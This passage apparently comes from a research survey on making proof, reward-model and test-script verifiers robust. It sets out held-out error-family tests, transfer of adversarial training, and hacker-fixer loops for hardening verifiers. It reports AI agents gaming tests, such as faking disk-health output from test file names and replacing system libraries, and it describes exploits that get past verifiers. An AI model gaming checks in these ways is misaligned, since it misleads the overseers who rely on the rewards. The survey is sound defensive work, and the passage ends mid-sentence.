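Two labellers can agree that a solution is wrong but assign its error to different families. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a given text, sorts errors into eight categories derived from one model's written critiques. When a different model wrote the critiques, the share of errors in the category "reversed reasoning" fell from 25.7% to 13.3%, and most of the difference moved to two other categories. A tester who relied on the second model to remove reversed reasoning might therefore leave in about half of the solutions the first model would have removed. A tester can reduce this risk by using two labellers and removing a solution if either assigns it to the held-out family.

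### Keeping the comparison fair

Removing a family also makes the training set smaller, and a verifier may get worse for that reason alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, had this difficulty when they measured the value of varied training data. They trained a proof verifier on about 20,900 labelled proofs, then retrained it with less variety in how they prompted models to write the proofs, in the sources of the problems, or in the models that wrote the proofs. The number of training steps stayed the same, but the amount of data didn't:

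| Training data | Share of data kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 76.8% |
| Less variety in prompting | 32.2% | 69.9% |
| Fewer problem sources | 44.0% | 72.9% |
| Fewer models | 38.7% | 74.1% |

The amount of data can't fully explain the drops, because the verifier that kept 44.0% did worse than the one that kept 38.7%. But the experiment doesn't show how much of each drop came from lost variety. In a leave-one-family-out test, the tester can avoid this problem by training the comparison verifier on the same total number of wrong solutions, drawn from all five families.

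The ratio of correct to wrong solutions should stay the same as well, because it affects how strict the verifier becomes. When Kong and colleagues gave their verifier additional difficult proofs, most of them wrong, its rejection of wrong proofs rose from 72.1% to 79.8%, but its acceptance of correct ones fell from 66.1% to 56.8%. Adding about 1,200 correct proofs raised acceptance of correct proofs to 81.4% and lowered rejection of wrong ones only to 77.0%.

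Even with balanced data, the seven verifiers will differ in strictness, so the tester should set each one's threshold to give the same false rejection rate. The correct solutions used to set the thresholds should include some that resemble the held-out errors. For example, a proof by induction validly assumes the claim for one number to prove it for the next, but a verifier trained against circular arguments might reject it.

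The training and test sets also need different problems. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) gave their training and test problems separate identifiers, but an audit found that 298 of 950 test items used problem statements that also appeared in training. Removing those items made little difference to the verifier's score in this case. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues split their data by theorem and kept restatements with different variable names on the same side of the split.

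#### Where the errors come from

A tester can plant errors in correct solutions, collect errors that models make when solving problems, or train a model to produce deceptive errors. If the same method supplies both the training and test errors, the verifier may learn to recognise the method. In an early version of the *LeanPRM* data, many wrong steps contained phrases that gave away the error, such as "unjustified" or "does not follow". A filter for such phrases removed 55.2% of the incorrect proofs, but only 2.3% when the models wrote proofs without seeing Lean's output. A verifier trained on the early version could have scored well by looking for these phrases, whichever family of errors the tester held out.

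Planted errors have the clearest labels. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of logical steps that a program has verified. They change one step in a controlled way, such as making it circular, and recompute the later steps as if the changed one were true. For most error types, a program then confirms that the changed step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The resulting solution has one planted error, whose type and location are known. But the method can produce only the errors that its templates describe.

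Models' own errors are more varied and harder to label. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses both sources to test proof checking. The model-written proofs add more kinds of errors, but some break the stated rules while being arguably correct in spirit.

Some evidence also suggests that training on planted errors doesn't always help with natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained on solutions in which planted errors were noticed and corrected. The planted errors were based on mistakes that such models tend to make, but the models still didn't learn to correct themselves. Correcting one's own work is a different task from verifying someone else's, so this result is a reason to test on natural errors, but it doesn't prove that planted ones are useless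 for verifiers.

#### Looking for leaks

Before training, the tester should search the remaining data for errors from the held-out family. If the labellers miss 10% of 2,000 circular arguments, 200 stay in the training set, which may be enough to teach the verifier to spot circular reasoning. A model prompted to look only for circularity will find some of the missed examples, and a person can read a random sample of what is left. The tester can also put 50 known examples back and retrain. If false acceptances drop sharply, even a few missed examples could have distorted the result.

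A verifier can also get credit for rejecting a wrong proof for a bad reason. Kong and colleagues compared the models' explanations with the experts' analyses. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of wrong proofs, but only 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts' analysis. In a leave-one-family-out test, the tester should report how often the verifier both rejected the solution and identified the held-out error.

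### How much of the protection carries over

Three false acceptance rates on the held-out family give the share of protection that carries over from the other families:

> share carried over = (F0 − Fout) / (F0 − Fall)

F0 is the false acceptance rate for the unhardened verifier, Fout is the rate for the one trained without the held-out family, and Fall is the rate for the one trained on all five families. Suppose these rates are 38%, 31% and 6% for misapplied theorems. Training on all five families lowers the rate by 32 percentage points, and training on the other four lowers it by 7, which is 7/32, or about 22%, of the full reduction.

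A share of 0% means that training on the other families didn't help, and 100% means that it helped as much as including the family itself. The share is negative if this training made the verifier worse on the family. Here are invented results for a full rotation, with every verifier set to reject 5% of correct solutions:

| Held-out family | F0 | Fout | Fall | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
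| Calculation slips | 20% | 8% | 5% | 80% |
| Unjustified steps | 44% | 30% | 16% | 50% |
| Misapplied theorems | 38% | 31% | 6% | 22% |
| Missing cases | 35% | 33% | 10% | 8% |
| Circular arguments | 30% | 32% | 7% | −9% |

In this example, the verifier learns little about missing cases or circularity from the other families. This would make sense if it had learned to check steps one at a time, because each step of a circular argument may follow from the previous one, and a missing case leaves no step to check.

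The average share is 30%, but attackers concentrate on the family the verifier handles worst, so the report should give every family's result. Developers would normally deploy the verifier trained on all five families. The Fout column is a rough guide to how that verifier might do on an unanticipated sixth family, though five families are a small sample for such a prediction.

The share can also be misleading when training on everything works badly. If Fall for misapplied theorems were 30% instead of 6%, the share would be 7/8, or 88%, but the verifier would still accept 31% of the errors. If F0 is 10% and Fall is 8%, a change of one percentage point in Fout shifts the share by 50 points. Reports should always give the three rates alongside the share.

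### How the choice of families decides the answer

A tester can get almost any result by defining the error families narrowly or broadly enough. Suppose one family contains proofs that forget the case n = 0 and another contains proofs that forget n = 1. A verifier trained on either will probably catch the other, since the same check finds both. The share carried over to the held-out family will be close to 100%, but it doesn't measure whether the verifier can catch a circular argument.

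A held-out family can also be too broad. One of Kong and colleagues' four categories of proof errors, "reasoning errors", includes unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims and calculation mistakes. Training a verifier without any of these would do little to teach it to check whether a step follows from the ones before it. The verifier would probably do badly on the held-out category, but only because its training had left out a skill that every proof verifier needs.

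Unjustified steps come close to this even as a separate family, because circular arguments and misapplied theorems are also steps without a proper justification. Published taxonomies draw the boundaries in different places. The table gives the closest match for each of the five families:

| Family | Closest class in *LeanPRM* | Closest category in *AdvancedMathBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation slips | Algebraic identity error; modular or divisibility error | Reasoning errors |
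| Unjustified steps | Unjustified assumption; invalid inequality bound | Reasoning errors or assumption errors |
| Misapplied theorems | Theorem misapplication (removed from the data) | Assumption errors |
| Missing cases | Missing case or side condition | Structural errors |
| Circular arguments | None | Reasoning errors |

Grouping errors by the check that catches them avoids the worst problems, though no taxonomy is correct for every purpose. Errors that need the same check belong in one family, and the tester should split any family that needs several unrelated checks. The tester can also run the test at two levels, such as holding out all missing cases in one run and only missing boundary cases in another. A large difference between the results would show that they depend heavily on how the family is defined. The definitions, like the rest of the claim, should be final before training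 begins.

### The nearest evidence from 2026

A brief literature search found no study that retrains a reasoning or proof verifier with one error type removed from its training data and then tests it on that type, though one may exist. The closest papers each leave out part of this test.

Yang and colleagues report their verifier's accuracy by error type. They sorted the 97 wrong proofs in their test set into three groups and compared the 8-billion-parameter verifier with the model it started from:

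| Error type | Number of proofs | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing unjustified assumptions | 15 | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete logical flow | 55 | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Inventing non-existent conclusions | 27 | 41.3% | 55.6% |

The verifier improved on every error type without becoming stricter. The overall accuracies imply that it rejected roughly one correct proof in ten both before and after training. But Yang and colleagues did not remove any of the three types from the training data, so their breakdown by type is not a held-out test. It gives F0 and Fall for each family, but not Fout. The verifier could have produced the same table by learning each type separately.

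Yang and colleagues came closer to holding out a family of errors when they retrained the verifier on less varied data. The errors varied with the prompt. Asking a model for a complete proof often produced faulty case analysis or invented lemmas, while asking it to fill gaps in an existing proof produced subtler omissions. But they measured accuracy on the whole test set, not on the kinds of error that the smaller training set lacked.

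Yang and colleagues also compared their verifier with OPC-R1-8B, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs. On test proofs from the dataset it was trained on, OPC-R1-8B scored 82.0%, compared with 70.8% for the starting model. On Yang and colleagues' test set, it scored 64.6%, compared with 71.6% for the starting model. Training had improved its accuracy on proofs from its own dataset and apparently reduced it on the other set. The two sets differ in problems, authors and style as well as errors, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

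#### Avoiding an error and detecting it

Kong and colleagues' results give little support to the hope that a model which rarely makes a certain error will also notice it in other proofs, and that a strong prover will therefore need less training as a verifier. Only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures when writing proofs (2.1%) were structural errors, such as incomplete arguments, but 25 of the 112 wrong proofs it accepted when checking various models' work (22.3%) had structural errors. Reasoning errors made up 27.7% of its own failures and 66.1% of the wrong proofs it accepted.

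These figures are shares of the model's mistakes, not the rates at which it wrongly accepts each type of error. If 22% of all the wrong proofs had structural errors, GPT-5.5 missed those errors no more often than others. The comparison shows that the model accepts some errors of a kind it seldom makes, but not that it is especially bad at catching such errors.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score for checking proofs hardly changed, from 48.2% to 48.3%. However, Kong and colleagues found that among 11 models, the better provers also tended to reject more wrong proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.784. This may be partly because the better provers were stricter overall, as they also tended to reject more correct proofs.

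#### Familiar errors in an unfamiliar style

Singh and colleagues tested a verifier on styles of logic it hadn't seen in training. The verifier checks whether a model has correctly translated a problem from ordinary language into formal statements for Z3, a program that determines whether such statements can all be true together. A translation can be wrong without changing Z3's answer, for example if "greater than" becomes "less than". The researchers trained one version of the verifier on 2,591 translations by a language model, and another on the same data plus 732 planted errors, including flipped comparisons, altered constants and reversed implications.

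They scored each version by the chance that it ranks a random correct translation above a random wrong one. On real translation errors, the planted examples raised the score only from 0.956 to 0.961. On six datasets in other logical styles, the examples raised it by 0.011 to 0.235, and the second version scored from 0.642 to 0.964.

This is good evidence that the verifier can apply what it learned to a new style, but it isn't evidence about new families of errors, because the test errors in all six datasets were also planted. The verifier improved on the tests with planted errors and hardly at all on the one with real errors, as one would expect if it had mainly learned to spot planted errors. But its score on real errors was already close to the maximum, and the second version had more training data, so the experiment can't show whether this explanation is right.

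Yang and colleagues found less transfer across writing styles. Their training raised accuracy by 5.2 points on the original test set, but by only 1.5 points when they rewrote the proofs in the style of a mathematics forum, 3.3 points in a textbook style and 2.5 points in a research article style.

#### Transfer to other collections of errors

*LeanPRM* has the broadest test of transfer between datasets. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on either their own data or PRM800K, an older collection of human-labelled solutions, for the same number of updates. The model trained on *LeanPRM* did better on four of five benchmarks. On olympiad proofs graded by people, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on correct and wrong proofs) was 66.4%, compared with 57.0% for the model trained on PRM800K.

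On the fifth benchmark, ProcessBench, it scored 74.9 against 83.0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the main reason is a difference in labelling. Their data count a step as wrong if it lacks a justification, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the validity of the solution. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but whenever training and test collections label unjustified steps differently, the measured carry-over will partly reflect that difference.

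Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed theorem misapplication from their verifier's training data, so that error class is almost a held-out family. Completing the test would require reliably labelled examples of misapplied theorems and a second verifier whose training data includes some of them. The team doesn't report accuracy by error class. They did train another verifier partly on the unfiltered data, and it scored higher on four of the five benchmarks. But it had 1,582 updates instead of 500, and some of its data came from an earlier procedure, so the improvement may be unrelated to the removed classes.

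In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to corrupt correct steps and another to detect the corruption, and report that this improves generalisation to novel errors. Their main evidence is that the verifier helped other models solve more problems. The gain over the best competing verifier averaged 3.4 percentage points, and 5.3 on problems unlike those in training. A verifier could achieve this by catching familiar kinds of error in unfamiliar problems, so these gains don't show that it detects new kinds of error.

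Chi and Wang's data are well suited to a leave-one-family-out test because each wrong solution contains one planted error of a known type. However, they trained on all the types together. Training on 20,000 examples raised the average score on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, which is weak transfer from formal logic to mathematics. They could remove circular arguments from the training data, retrain the verifier and calculate what share of the improvement carries over to that error type, but they would still have to confirm the result on natural errors.

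## How far protection carries from one attack family to another

Researchers have run tests close to the leave-one-family-out design on image classifiers, speech detectors and models that score text. Protection usually carried over between attacks that work in similar ways, but much less reliably between attacks that work differently. Some of the "unseen" attacks in these tests were closely related to those used in training.

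### Images with unforeseen distortions

In 2019, researchers mostly trained image classifiers against attacks that make small changes to the pixels, and tested them on the same attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 classifiers, each against one of eight attacks, and tested them on a wider range of attacks. Two of the eight, L∞ and L2, were already standard. L∞ limits the change to any single pixel value, and L2 limits the combined size of all the changes. The other six, including warping and artificial fog and snow, were reserved for testing defences that had not trained on them.

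For each attack, the researchers divided a classifier's accuracy by the accuracy of a classifier trained against that attack, then multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means that training on something else worked as well as training on the attack itself.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ | Average score on the six reserved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
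| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Best mix of L∞ and L2 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

By the carry-over formula, adapted to these averages, L2 training gave roughly 43% of the protection that training on each reserved attack would have given, and the strongest L∞ training gave 21%. Training on both attacks took twice the compute of L2 training and added almost no protection. AugMix, which blends random alterations of ordinary images and uses no attacks, raised the average score of another classifier from 13.2 to 23.2.

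The best feature of this design is that it tests each attack at six sizes, chosen to make the attacks comparable in difficulty. An L2-trained classifier seemed to resist warping well at small sizes but not at large ones. The attacks are public, though, so they stay held out only if developers don't train on them.

### Speech from unfamiliar generators

The ASVspoof contests test detectors that distinguish genuine speech from synthetic or converted speech. According to the organisers' paper *ASVspoof 2019* (2021), the 2019 contest used six speech generators for its training and development data. The evaluation data came from 11 new generators and two of the original six. *Texture-based Presentation Attack Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) identifies these two as A4 and A6, relabelled A16 and A19 in the evaluation data.

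Eleven new attacks make a broad test, but the development data contained only familiar attacks, so teams couldn't use it to test their detectors on new ones.

Detectors have since become very accurate on this test. Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection*, report an equal error rate of 0.56% for the best of three detectors. This is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. They then retrained the detectors without two of the four text-to-speech generators at a time:

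| Generators left out | Best detector's equal error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56% |
| A1 and A2 | 1.25% |
| A1 and A3 | 1.01% |
| A1 and A4 | 17.81% |
| A2 and A3 | 1.52% |
| A2 and A4 | 0.52% |
| A3 and A4 | 0.56% |

The best detector needed either A1 or A4 in its training data, and its error rate rose about thirtyfold when both were left out. When A4 was left out along with A2 or A3, the best detector lost nothing, though the two weaker detectors got worse. The jump therefore can't be explained by A16, an evaluation attack that repeats A4 and becomes unknown when A4 is left out. Good results on unknown attacks can depend on one or two families in the training data.

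Two contests later, ASVspoof 5 used a stricter design. Its training, development and evaluation data contain 8, 8 and 16 attacks, with no overlap (*A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5*, 2026). The organisers' paper, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), reports that some attacks also include adversarial changes, which were new to the series. The detector that had an error rate of 0.56% on the 2019 data had one of 25.43% on ASVspoof 5. New attacks are not the only possible reason for the increase, because the recordings are also more varied.

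Teams did much better when they could use outside data and pretrained speech models. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) reports results for a system that checks both the speaker's identity and whether the speech is genuine. Its cost, where 0 is perfect, was 0.2814 without these resources and 0.0756 with them. For individual attacks, the cost ranged from 0.084 to 0.630 without them and from 0.037 to 0.197 with them. Attack A28 had the highest cost in both cases.

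A system in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reached 0.092 with a single pretrained model. However, its training included all seven audio compression formats in the evaluation data, so none of those formats was new to it.

### Three kinds of text scorer

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* has the most detailed transfer results for language models. Besides reward models, it covers retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search query, and rerankers, which read the query and each passage together to put the passages in order. The researchers used five attacks:

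| Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Crude edits | Inserts, deletes or swaps characters and words |
| HotFlip | Uses the scorer's gradient to choose replacement tokens |
| Plausible swaps | Substitutes words that another language model considers likely in context |
| Sentence injection | Adds an unrelated sentence to a good text |
| Query injection | Pastes the search query into an irrelevant passage |

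The first three attacks edit a bad text until it scores higher than the good ones, testing 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. Sentence injection counts as successful if the good text's score rises at all, so its success rates aren't comparable with the other attacks' rates.

Three of the training methods use one-step versions of the crude edits (HotFlip and injection) and mostly penalise the scorer when an altered text outscores the original. A fourth, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts the numbers that represent each token in the direction that most increases the scorer's error. The fifth rewards the scorer for giving paraphrases similar scores, and none of the five trains on plausible swaps.

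The researchers trained scorers at three strengths with each method and calculated the rank correlation between training strength and robustness. In the table, positive numbers always mean that stronger training went with more robustness. (The paper reports the injection results with the opposite sign.)

| Scorer and attack | Crude-edit training | HotFlip training | PGD training | Injection training | Paraphrase training |
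|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever: crude edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Retriever: HotFlip | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Retriever: plausible swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Retriever: sentence injection | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Retriever: query injection | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Reranker: crude edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
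| Reranker: HotFlip | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Reranker: plausible swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reranker: sentence injection | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Reranker: query injection | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Reward model: crude edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Reward model: HotFlip | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Reward model: plausible swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
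| Reward model: sentence injection | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Training on one kind of edit made every scorer more robust to the other kinds. Transfer between edits and injection was weaker and less consistent, and for rerankers it was sometimes negative. But a correlation measures how consistently robustness rises, not by how much. Crude-edit training has a correlation of 0.87 with the retriever's robustness to HotFlip, yet even with this training at full strength, HotFlip always succeeded, needing an average of 24 steps instead of 16.

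The attack success rates for reward models trained at medium strength give a better idea of the size of the effect. The average number of steps is in brackets, with failed attacks counted as 512 steps.

| Training | Crude edits | HotFlip | Plausible swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
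| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Injection | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

At full strength, HotFlip training cut the success rate of crude edits to 30.3%, almost the same as the 29.7% with crude-edit training. Crude-edit training gave only about half as much protection against HotFlip as HotFlip training did, cutting the attack's success rate to 70.0%, compared with 42.0%. For rerankers, medium-strength injection training cut the success rate of sentence injection from 21.1% to 0.2%, while crude-edit training raised it to 23.0%.

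Plausible swaps are the only attack here that every training method left out, and they still worked 97.0% of the time against the combined reward model. The attacker needed more steps, so the training gave a little protection. Some of the successful attacks may not be real failures of the reward model, because a plausible word swap can improve a text.

The attack budget also affects how good a defence looks. With a smaller search of up to 128 steps, full-strength crude-edit training appeared to cut the success rate of crude edits against a retriever from 72% to 9%. With the full search, it cut the rate only from nearly 100% to 78%.

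Combined training hardly reduced ordinary performance. The average ranking score rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers, while the reward model's accuracy at predicting which reply people prefer fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

### An image detector with three unseen attacks

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested transfer in a system where one network classifies an image and a second, the verifier, decides whether to accept the classification. They trained the verifier on images that fooled the classifier, using PGD with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value. They then attacked the verifier with PGD and three attacks they had not used in training.

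The bypass rate is the share of images that fooled the classifier and got past the verifier. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain photographs of objects, and SVHN contains house numbers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (used in training) | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AA+Refine | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| CW with an L2 limit | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

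The verifier rejected 5.1% to 5.6% of unaltered images. It improves on four older kinds of detector, which let through at least 97% of successful attacks aimed directly at them, but most PGD attacks still got past it on every dataset.

Tests with APGD and AA+Refine give little evidence about transfer to new families. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. AA+Refine uses PGD to improve images from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Both have the same limit of 8/255. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) calls an adversary unforeseen only if it can make every change the defender planned for and others as well. By this definition, APGD and AA+Refine are new ways to search for attacks the defender had already planned for.

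CW differs from the training attack in strength as well as in kind. On the small CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, its L2 limit of 3.0 includes every change allowed in training, the largest of which has a length of about 1.7. Spread evenly, a change at that limit would alter each colour value by nearly 14/255. On STL-10, whose images have nine times as many pixels, the same limit spread evenly allows less than 5/255, and the largest training change has a length of about 5.2. (These calculations assume the images kept their original sizes.) CW therefore succeeded where it could make larger changes overall than the training attack, and did worse than PGD where it couldn't. The results don't show how much of its success came from the new kind of change and how much from the extra size.

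During training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also made their attack images imitate the classifier's typical internal activity for the target class, a pattern they call an activation signature. This made the verifier better at classifying unaltered images but easier to bypass. The PGD bypass rate on CIFAR-10 was 57.2% with the signatures and 51.1% without them.

### Shared cause or learned signature

We should expect protection to carry over when two attack families exploit the same weakness and training removes it. If a scorer gives too much weight to individual words, for example, misspellings and word substitutions can both exploit this, and correcting the weighting should help against both. But a scorer can instead learn to detect a signature, a trace left by one attack family. Learning to penalise garbled spelling won't help against an attack that exploits the same weakness with correctly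 spelled words.

If stronger training removes a weakness that attack families share, it should improve protection against both the trained family and the others. If it teaches the model a signature of the trained family, protection against that family should keep rising while protection against the others rises little or falls. L∞ training on images produced the first pattern and then the second as the perturbation limit increased. Up to a limit of 4, scores on the trained and reserved attacks rose together. Between 4 and 32, the L∞ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1 while the average on the reserved attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Lower accuracy on unaltered images may explain part of the fall, but the strongest L2 training reduced that accuracy even more and still averaged 50.5 on the reserved attacks.

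The evidence suggests that different text edits exploit a shared weakness that training only partly removes. Training on crude edits made scorers more resistant to plausible swaps, which use real words, so the scorers had not just learned to recognise misspellings. Yet plausible swaps still succeeded 95.0% of the time after the reward model's strongest crude-edit training. Injection is harder to explain because training on it helped reward models resist edits but did not similarly help rerankers. Whether two attack families share a cause therefore seems to depend on the scorer as well as the attacks.

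With fake speech, the explanations overlap because a detector can only look for traces of the generator. A learned signature carries over to new generators that leave the same trace. That could explain why either A1 or A4 was enough for the best detector, although Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues did not identify a shared acoustic feature.

The image verifier's nearly equal bypass rates under PGD, APGD and AA+Refine fit both explanations, since all three attacks can produce the same kind of noise. Testing L2 attacks at several sizes, as Kang and colleagues did, would help distinguish the effect of a new kind of change from that of a larger one. The uneven transfer between sneaky-prover rewards also fits both.

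A tester can check for a learned signature more directly by separating the traces an attack leaves from the error itself. For a proof verifier, the tester can supplement the correct proofs in the attacker's style with wrong proofs rewritten to remove that style but keep the false step. If the verifier accepts more of the wrong proofs after the rewriting, it has been relying on the style.

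## Program-based verifiers hardened by weak models and attacked by stronger ones

Many verifiers that score software agents are test scripts that run after the agent finishes and assign the reward. These scripts can check only what their writers thought to check. The paper *Terminal-Bench* introduced Terminal Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests.

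An agent can therefore earn the reward with work that passes the checks but doesn't do the task, or by interfering with the checks themselves. One task asked for a program that reads diagnostic data from disks and reports their health. One agent passed with a program that ignored the data and based its reports on the names of the test files. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,632 successful attacks by frontier models into overlapping categories. In 62% of them, the agent's work passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 12%, the agent replaced or altered system tools or standard libraries.

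Two 2026 studies by overlapping teams tested whether a weaker model can harden such scripts well enough to stop attacks by a stronger one, which the teams call weak-to-strong hardening. Developers have to harden verifiers with the models they have now, but those verifiers may later have to judge more capable ones.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Both studies use a loop in which models take turns attacking and repairing the verifier. In the later version, by Zeng and colleagues, it works like this:

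1. **Separate.** The system moves grading into a fresh sandbox and copies in only a listed set of the agent's output files.
2. **Attack.** A "hacker" model reads the verifier's code and gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. A judging model decides whether a rewarded attempt was really a cheat.
3. **Patch.** A "fixer" model studies the successful attack and edits the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of files to copy.
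4. **Check honest solutions.** A reviewing model looks for checks that the patch removed or weakened. All the stored honest solutions must still pass. A "solver" model, which sees neither the verifier nor the reference solution, must then complete the task from scratch.
5. **Accept or retry.** If any of these checks fails, the fixer learns why and tries again. Otherwise the patched verifier becomes the target of the next attack.

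The loop runs for at most 15 rounds and can stop early if all three attacks in a round fail.

The solver in step 4 catches problems that the stored solutions miss. In an image classifier task, one patched verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new honest one, because the system no longer copied a file that the new solution needed. The fixer put that file back on the list of files to copy and kept the stronger checks.

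The earlier version, by Zhong and colleagues, has the same hacker, fixer and solver roles but runs the tests in the same environment as the agent. It also lets the fixers share general patches, because many tasks use the same grading code and each fixer would otherwise have to solve the same problem again.

### Gemini 3 Flash as the defender

In the June 2026 study, Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer, then attacked the hardened verifiers with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, they also attacked with Claude Opus 4.7. Neither attacking model could read the verifier. In some attempts the models received a publicly reported exploit as a hint, and in others they received only the instruction to cheat.

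The 100 KernelBench tasks in the study share one general verifier, so the researchers tested it on only one task, multiplying two matrices. They used 15 published exploits for 133 hinted attempts, and each model made 49 attempts without hints. An attack succeeded if the verifier accepted the output as correct and reported at least a twelvefold speed-up. The table gives success rates per attempt.

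| Verifier | Gemini 3.1 Pro, hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | Opus 4.7, hints | Opus 4.7, no hints | Honest solutions accepted (Gemini, Opus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 44% | 61% | 98%, 90% |
| Round 2 | 17% | 2% | 11% | 2% | 98%, 90% |
| Round 5 | 41% | 61% | 15% | 2% | 98%, 92% |
| Round 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98%, 92% |
| Round 13 (final) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98%, 92% |
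| Final, uncorrected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0%, 0% |

The verifier that the loop produced, shown in the last row, stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution, because on this benchmark the loop had checked its patches only against the reference solution. Zhong and colleagues then showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed, asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass, and applied the same changes to the earlier versions. With this correction, the final version accepted honest solutions and still stopped every attack. In round 5, the correction raised Gemini's attack success rate without hints from 0% to 61%, so that version had been stopping those attacks with checks that also blocked honest solutions.

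The researchers generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier. They argue that an attacker who sees neither the verifier nor its verdicts would submit the same work each time. That is reasonable for such an attacker, but it means no outside attacker adapted to the hardened verifier. The 0% result shows resistance to stronger models but doesn't show resistance to a new adversary trained against the finished verifier.

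Another version of the loop shows that a failed attack during hardening can be weak evidence of robustness. Its hacker couldn't read the verifier, and its fixers didn't share patches. The loop stopped after two rounds and labeled the verifier robust, but Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of attempts without hints and 44% with them, the same rates as before hardening.

Terminal Bench was harder to protect because its tasks have little in common. Zhong and colleagues hardened the verifiers for 77 of these tasks, again with Gemini 3 Flash, and attacked them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39.2% to 16.7% without hints, and from about 50% to 39% when it was given one of eight published exploits as a hint. The most successful of these exploits still worked in 72.9% of attempts, down from 87.3%. The share of honest attempts that the verifiers accepted also fell, from 76.1%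 to 65.2%.

Some of these "attacks" were honest solutions by a model that had ignored the instruction to cheat. With those filtered out by a judging model, hardening still lowered the success rate of attacks without hints from 31.5% to 12.7%. But when the in-loop hacker couldn't read the verifier, hardening raised the success rate of hinted attacks from 42.9% to 50.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the patches added code that those attacks could exploit.

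Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the script. One asked the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Three attack conditions

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested the later version of the loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna for the hardening and attacked with GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had chosen tasks that Luna could both solve honestly and cheat on, so the results don't show how common weak verifiers are. Each attacker made three attempts per task in each of three conditions:

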